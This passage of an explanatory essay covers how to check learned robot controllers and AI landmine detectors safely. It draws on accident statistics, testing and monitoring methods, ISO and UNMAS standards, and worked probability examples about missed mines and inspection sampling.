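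Injuries are more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. In Germany, DGUV recorded 138 to 377 reportable accidents a year from 2005 to 2012, of which 3 to 15 were serious. The German figures include some automatic machines that are not robots. Accidents fell while the number of installed robots rose from 126,000 to about 162,000.

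None of these sources gives the number of hours people spent inside the fence, so we can't calculate the risk per check. But OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, testing, repair and adjustment rather than normal operation. Robots presumably spend far more time in normal operation, so an hour inside the cell is probably much more dangerous than an hour beside a closed fence.

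In November 2023, a robotics company employee in his forties died in South Korea while inspecting a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The news agency Yonhap reported that he was checking the robot's sensor when the arm seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, apparently after failing to distinguish him from a box. His safety near the robot depended on the sensor he was checking. News reports did not establish whether the robot used a learned model to recognize boxes.

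A sensor check can also restart a robot that is working as designed. In another of OSHA's examples, a service worker cleaned a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the arm struck the worker. Putting the robot in manual mode, or switching off the power and locking it, would have prevented this.

Training does not make it safe to go inside the fence while a robot is running automatically. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the 1984 death of a die-casting operator with 15 years of experience. A robot trapped him against a steel safety bar three weeks after he took a one-week robotics course. OSHA describes what appears to be the same accident, and the possible causes it lists include a poorly placed post and a fence that let someone enter without stopping the robot.

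### When the robot's movements are learned

Some newer robots use a model trained on many examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. A conventional program moves the arm along nearly the same path each time if the part and its surroundings stay the same, but a learned model may produce a different path because the light has changed or because it generates movements with some randomness. One successful rehearsal of a learned model therefore gives much less assurance about the next run than a rehearsal of a conventional program.

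Suppose a robot controlled by a learned model makes a dangerous movement in one run out of 100. A single rehearsal has a 1% chance of revealing it, and 100 rehearsals have a 63% chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs in a row without a dangerous movement. At two minutes each, that is ten hours of watching, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the company retrains the model, the tester may have to start again.

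Slowing the robot down may also change what it does. A learned controller often reacts to new images as the arm moves, so at a slower speed it receives a different sequence of images and may produce different movements. A slow rehearsal can still show whether the gripper fits around a part, but it is weaker evidence of the path the arm will take at full speed.

Both problems are reasons to keep the operator outside the fence for most of the testing. If each run inside carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing the operator, 300 runs would carry about a 1 in 3,300 chance, almost a third of the British yearly limit for workers. Watching from outside would avoid nearly all of that risk.

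Testers can do many more runs in simulation. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team used a video-generating model to predict how robots with learned control policies would behave. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials and also used it to look for unsafe behaviour. Testers can simulate a person's hand beside a tool without endangering anyone. But a generated video may look convincing and still misrepresent forces or contact between objects, so testers have to check a sample of the model's predictions on a real robot.

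Another approach is to monitor the robot while it works. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a detector to estimate from a robot model's internal signals whether the current attempt would fail, and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. A robot can deliver a part perfectly and still hit a bystander on the way, so a monitor for people's safety also needs examples of robots endangering people.

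False alarms matter too. If ten runs in 1,000 are dangerous, a monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly stops 2% of the others will make 8 useful stops and about 20 needless ones. That is worthwhile if a needless stop lasts a minute. But DGUV warns that staff may bypass safety devices to get production going again, so they may soon switch off a monitor that stops the line too often.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

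The most dependable protection is a separate safety system that the learned model cannot override. This system can keep the arm within a fixed area, cap its speed and stop it when a person approaches. These functions already exist for conventional robots, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now includes the rules for robots that share a space with people. ISO's list of the main changes includes those rules and cybersecurity, but not learned control.

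Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as someone comes closer. With the illustrative values from the table, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about a metre while a full-speed arm reacts and brakes, and the arm covers another 70 centimetres. The system must begin stopping the arm when the person is about 1.7 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. When the arm runs at reduced speed, about 36 centimetres is enough. Many factories don't have room for the longer distance.

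Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. Whether contact is safe depends on what the robot is holding, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can be dangerous from a screwdriver. ISO (2025) says in its part on finished installations that only the application, which includes the tool and workpiece, can be validated as suitable for working alongside people. A robot controlled by a learned model that can pick up a new tool on request may end up working outside the validated application. The safety system could limit it to approved tools, or stop it from moving near people while it holds anything else.

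With these limits in place, the operator can test from outside the fence whether the arm stays within its boundary and stops in time when a dummy moves towards it. They no longer have to predict every path. Most of the results should still hold after the company retrains the model, as long as the safety system, tools and speeds stay the same.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, similarly requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. People can still be injured inside that space, so the rule works best where they stay out of it or the force limits are low.

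Cutting the power is a standard way to stop a fixed robot arm, but a two-legged humanoid robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. DGUV's guide describes another kind of stop, in which the machine halts under control and keeps its power. This could let a humanoid stay balanced, but the person nearby would then depend on the control system still working. If there is time, the robot could instead crouch or sit before the power goes off.

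ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of a robot moving on a mobile platform, and it excludes service robots that the public can approach. ISO has begun work on another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. In 2025, a study group at IEEE, the engineering association, proposed that standards for humanoids address how to classify them, measure their stability and make them safe around people. Until such rules exist, a company testing a walking robot can hang it from an overhead support and keep everyone farther away than the robot could fall or reach.

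## Mine clearance: confirming on foot what an AI detector reports

Declaring land free of mines is consequential because people will then farm it, build on it and let their children play there. Software can now help propose that declaration by searching drone photographs for mines. The surest way to check the proposal is to search the ground, which exposes the deminer to any mine the software missed. But mines don't move, so the deminer can usually take as long as the check needs.

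Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, which Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues cite in *SULAND_v2* (2026). Civilians made up 90% of the casualties whose status was known. The Monitor counts deminers separately from civilians, so the other 10% were deminers and soldiers, probably mostly soldiers. That share is only a loose upper limit on deminers' casualties. Calculating their risk per day of demining would also require the number of days they worked.

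### How drones narrow the search

A survey that uses drones typically goes like this:

1. Surveyors interview residents and study military records and satellite images. GICHD's *Land Release Research Agenda*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, calls this non-technical survey and says that it takes place without entering the hazardous area.
2. A drone photographs the area in overlapping strips. It has to fly at about 10 to 20 metres to pick out plastic mines the size of a mobile phone, according to NV's *UK researcher develops drone system to detect plastic landmines*.
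3. An image-recognition model draws a box around each object that resembles a mine and gives it a confidence score.
4. An analyst reviews the boxes and marks likely mines on a map.
5. Surveyors use these finds and the other evidence to draw a boundary around the ground that deminers need to search.

Software can also help choose which fields to survey first. An automated tool called GRIT partly shaped Ukraine's demining plan for 2026. A mistake at that stage sends a team to the wrong field, which is much easier to correct than telling a farmer that a mined field is safe.

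### What the standards require before release

The UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes the International Mine Action Standards, which national authorities adapt into their own rules. UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009), as amended in 2019, separates suspected areas from confirmed ones. An area is suspected if the evidence is indirect, such as unused farmland or a doubtful military record, and confirmed if the evidence is direct, such as a visible mine part, a crater or an accident at a known spot. Fear of mines alone is not enough to put land in either category.

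Land can leave these categories in three ways. The authority can cancel the suspicion after non-technical survey, or reduce the area after technical survey, which traditionally meant examining the ground with detectors or machines. Otherwise, deminers clear the land by removing or destroying all explosives down to a specified depth. All three require the same confidence. A search that finds nothing must "reasonably have been expected to find evidence of contamination" had there been any.

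A new edition followed in January 2026, and it recognizes that remote sensing can serve as technical survey if it has been properly tested, according to UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026), a report on a Geneva conference that April. Angela De Santis of the Swiss demining foundation FSD, who helped write the new edition, said its most important change was that authorities now release land when the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it. A drone survey can therefore count as evidence, but a person or machine still has to remove any mine it finds.

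The rules on liability make the testing especially important. Under the 2019 text, a demining organization that follows the approved procedure is in principle not liable if someone later steps on a mine it missed. If an authority approves a drone survey that works badly in long grass, an operator could follow the rules exactly, leave mines behind and owe the victims nothing, though the state would remain responsible.

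### What detectors have found in trials

Lekhak and colleagues tested 35 versions of AI detectors on photographs of replica surface mines. The training pictures came from Italy. On similar ground, the best detector scored 0.908 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding mines and avoiding false alarms. On pictures from the United States, a different detector did best, scoring 0.799 and finding 67.5% of the mines marked in the pictures. Several pictures may show the same mine, so the share of mines it missed in every picture could be lower than 32.5%.

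Lekhak and colleagues also had to correct the data. The original labellers had missed some mines, marked objects that were not mines, and swapped the names of the two mine types in the American set. Correcting the swapped names alone raised the scores of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points on that set. An analyst reviewing a detector's boxes can make the same kinds of mistake.

*Buried mines.* *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), a preprint, compares nine kinds of sensor at a test field in Pawnee, Oklahoma. The Demining Research Community, which runs the field, says the site holds 150 items of ordnance at various depths and teams collected the data between June 2023 and June 2024. The preprint rates the sensors with an index based on people interpreting the data, which measures what a sensor makes visible to a person,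 and an AI model might find less.

| Target | Method | Detected | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the surface | Ordinary camera on a drone | 94.8%, but only 45.4% clear enough to identify uniquely | Oklahoma, at 12 m |
| On the surface | Best AI detector on new terrain | 67.5% of mines marked in the pictures | Replica mines, United States |
| Buried, iron or steel | Handheld metal detector | Over 95% | Oklahoma |
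| Buried, plastic | Handheld metal detector | Under 10% | Oklahoma |
| Buried, plastic | Ground-penetrating radar on a cart | 55.6% | Oklahoma |
| Buried, plastic | Ground-penetrating radar on a drone | 18.2% | Oklahoma, at 0.5 m |

The cart and the drone carried different radars over different test plots, so height may not explain the whole gap between them. AI models have also done poorly with buried mines. *HoloMine* (2025) used computer-generated images, and its best models scored about 69% on a measure that penalizes both missed mines and false alarms. The paper calls this unsatisfactory for landmine detection.

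All these results come from trials. In a live minefield, nobody knows how many mines there are until the ground has been cleared, so a detection rate can't be reliably measured before then. Demining organizations could get more realistic figures by recording what the AI reports before clearance and comparing it with what deminers dig up.

Plants also make mines harder to detect. Baur's 2025 dissertation, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, presents a way to estimate how much vegetation will reduce a model's detection rate. An authority could use such estimates to decide where a photograph with no detections counts as evidence that no mines are present.

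Suppose a field has a 10% chance of containing one mine. If the mine would be on the surface, and the survey uses a camera that detects 94.8% of surface items, finding nothing cuts the chance to about 0.6%. If the mine would be buried and made of plastic, and the survey uses drone radar that detects 18.2% of such mines, finding nothing cuts the chance only to 8.3%. Both reports would read "no mines found", but the second survey could hardly meet the standard's test.

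### Why checking the alarms is not enough

A false alarm makes a deminer dig where there is no mine, while a missed mine can injure people who use the land later. Nearly four in ten people injured by explosive ordnance in poor settings die, according to research that Stacey Pizzino of the University of Queensland presented in Geneva.

False alarms and missed mines also occur in different places. Imagine a drone surveys 10,500 plots, each 10 metres square, and 100 of them contain a mine. The detector flags 500 plots, 90 correctly and 410 wrongly. Deminers who check only the flagged plots will correct all 410 false alarms, none of which would have hurt a villager. The ten missed mines are in the 10,000 plots that the detector reported clear. To find them all, deminers would have to search those plots too, which cover 20 times as much ground as the flagged ones.

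False alarms still do some harm. A deminer who has dug up 80 bits of scrap in a row may dig less carefully at the next signal, and each needless hole delays work somewhere else. Real finds can be sparse. Karen Chandler of the US State Department said that US-trained deminers in Ukraine had cleared 672 square miles and removed more than 260,000 items. That is about one item for every 6,700 square metres, a little less than the area of a football pitch.

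If nobody checks a false alarm, safe land stays closed. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization calculated that 3,500 hectares released in Ukraine's Kharkiv and Mykolaiv regions had yielded the equivalent of about 5 million loaves of bread and 1.2 million litres of oil by October 2025. GICHD (2011) complained that teams were fully clearing too much land that cheaper surveys could have released. A farmer who cannot wait may plough a closed field anyway.

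### Two checks and a shared blind spot

A second check can find most of the mines the first one missed. Suppose a field contains 100 mines and a detector finds 90 of them, leaving 10. If a second check also finds 90% of those, one mine remains.

This works only if the mines the first check missed are no harder than average for the second check to find. Suppose that eight of ten missed mines are under thick grass, and the second check is another drone camera that cannot see through it. The second check would find 90% of the other two, leaving about 8.2 mines. A person reviewing the same photographs might recognize that a reported mine is a stone, but could not find a mine that the photographs don't show.

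The Oklahoma results show how much the choice of second sensor matters. The table is based on a hypothetical 100 buried mines, half of them iron or steel and half plastic. Deminers first use a metal detector that finds 95% of the metal mines and 10% of the plastic ones. The calculation treats mines of the same material as equally hard to find, which makes both second checks look better than they would be in practice.

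| Second check | Metal mines left | Plastic mines left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 45 |
| Another metal detector | 0.1 | 40.5 |
| Radar on a cart | At most 2.5 | 20 |

The second metal detector finds nearly all the remaining metal mines but leaves about 41 mines in total. The radar's detection rate is lower than the metal detector's headline 95%, but it leaves at most 22.5 mines because it can detect some that the first check couldn't. Even 22.5 would be far too many in a field that someone is about to plough.

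Before relying on two checks together, an organization should bury inert mines of the local types in local soil and record which ones both checks miss. The checks' separate detection rates don't show how often both miss the same mine.

### How many clean plots are enough?

Inspectors can also search a sample of the land after a survey or clearance. GICHD (2012) describes this as quality control, to be used alongside quality assurance, which covers the competence and procedures of the people doing the work. Inspectors can sample the 10,000 plots that the detector reported clear. The table shows how many randomly chosen plots they must search, finding no mines, to be 95% confident of each claim. It assumes that they find every mine in a plot they search and, for illustration, that each plot takes one deminer two days.

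| Claim about the 10,000 plots | Plots to find clean | Deminer-days | Average number of mines in a sample this size if ten remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 contain a mine | 294 | 588 | 0.3 |
| Fewer than 10 contain a mine | About 2,590 | About 5,180 | 2.6 |
| None contains a mine | 9,500 | 19,000 | 9.5 |

With ten mines left, inspectors checking a sample of 294 plots would still find none about 74% of the time. A sample that size can expose a very bad survey, but it cannot show that land is free of mines. To support that claim, inspectors would have to search almost every plot again. If they find only 90% of the mines in the plots they search, even searching all 10,000 would not give 95% confidence that none remain.

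The last column also measures the deminers' exposure, since they might set off any mine in the sample. In the break-even model, a more accurate machine usually weakens the case for sending someone closer. Here the danger to deminers falls along with the number of mines left for villagers to find, so a better detector mainly increases the days of work per mine found. That time is often the stronger argument against searching everything on foot, because the same deminers could be clearing a field that is known to be mined.

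The calculation requires inspectors to choose plots at random. If soldiers laid the mines in rows, inspectors may find more by following the likely rows, but the table's confidence levels then no longer apply. Where improvised bombs are present, GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* recommends relying more on accreditation and quality assurance than on later inspection, partly because the bombs are often in buildings and partly because detecting them can depend heavily on the user's skill.

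UNMAS does not think formal inspection is always necessary after clearance, but it wants authorities to monitor released land over a longer period. Monitoring can reveal a bad procedure, and a resident who recognizes a mine may report it in time. But it also makes the people using the land part of the final check, and some may discover a missed mine by stepping on it. Authorities should therefore not rely on monitoring instead of testing the survey method beforehand.

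### Checking before anyone walks there

Several methods can check a drone survey without first sending a deminer across the area.

| Method | What it can add | What it may miss | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor on a drone | Heat differences, or metal below the surface | Deep or plastic mines, depending on the sensor | Nobody in the minefield |
| Ground robot | Radar or a metal detector close to the soil | Mines on ground too steep or overgrown to reach | Nobody, unless someone has to recover it |
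| Dogs or rats | The smell of explosives, whatever the casing | Mines with too little scent, or when the animal is tired | The animal, and a handler who stays on cleared ground |
| Mechanical clearance | Force that detonates or breaks up mines | Mines that are too deep, or damaged but still live | A driver in an armoured cab, or nobody if it is remotely controlled |

Thermal cameras can reveal some mines because metal and plastic exchange heat with the soil at different rates. *AMLID* (2025) provides 12,078 drone images of 21 mine types for developing detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras. The mines in its images lay on the surface, and thick vegetation can hide mines from both cameras. An airborne metal detector would be a more independent second check. *Advancing Operational Landmine Detection Through UAV-Based Multi-Sensor Sensing and Artificial Intelligence* reports that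 one showed potential for surveying large areas quickly while keeping operators out of danger. It would presumably have trouble with plastic mines too.

Ground robots can get much of the benefit of working close to the soil without putting a person at risk. Researchers have driven a team of robots with different sensors over a mock minefield and mapped targets to within 10 centimetres. But participants at a meeting recorded by GICHD (2025) also wanted robots for mine action to be cheap to run and maintain. If a robot only locates mines, someone still has to excavate them. In the same discussion, Norwegian People's Aid, a clearance organization, called for more research on protective equipment for people who dig.

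Under the 2026 edition of the standards, each of these methods can contribute evidence, but none automatically counts as proof. The national authority decides whether the evidence is good enough, and for remote sensing that includes proper testing. A drone or a dog can help show that land contains no mines, but mined land is not cleared until the mines are removed or destroyed. A machine can destroy mines, but teams commonly follow it with dogs or detectors because it can leave live fragments behind.

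These methods also work well in sequence. A machine could go first where it won't ruin the soil, followed by dogs and then deminers searching a sample on foot. An employer with a duty to reduce risk should use such methods before sending anyone in, provided each makes the next person safer and doesn't just repeat the first survey.

### How far clearance organizations would trust AI

At the Geneva meeting, James Cowan, who runs the HALO Trust, a large clearance charity, made the strongest case for speed. He said many countries would miss their treaty deadlines at the current pace, and that the new standard permits organizations to release land on evidence instead of holding it back out of fear. HALO's workforce fell from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months. Cowan thinks a smaller, more skilled staff with better detectors and semi-autonomous machines can achieve more. That may be true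 where surveys can rule out large areas, but losing so many staff gives an organization a reason to want the machines to work and doesn't show that they do. ISS Africa's *New technologies to address explosive hazards in Africa* makes a similar case for drones and deep learning as budgets shrink.

Humanity & Inclusion, another charity, argued that organizations now need to trust the decisions the standard allows. Others had more doubts, according to UNMAS. The Libyan Mine Action Centre worried about how to put AI into national standards while remaining accountable to communities. Speakers at a side event run by the company Subsphere warned that exaggerated marketing hides AI's technical limits, and recommended using AI as a consultant to human judgement. Lekhak and colleagues likewise describe remote sensing as support for surveys, not a replacement for clearance.

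Rabie Al Jawashi, founder of the Libyan clearance group Free Fields, said the sector still hadn't settled whether a drone survey can stand alone. His group first tried drones in 2016. Based on the trial results, a drone survey might be enough to rule out surface mines on bare ground, if the authority has tested the system on the local mines and nobody has reason to suspect buried ones. It is not enough for buried plastic mines or ground under thick vegetation.

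In active war zones, scattered mines often stay close to the surface, but they may later become buried or hidden, NV reports. Authorities could therefore photograph accessible land early and keep the pictures, even if clearance is years away. Deminers could then use the old photographs to locate mines that soil has since covered, although floods may have moved some of them.
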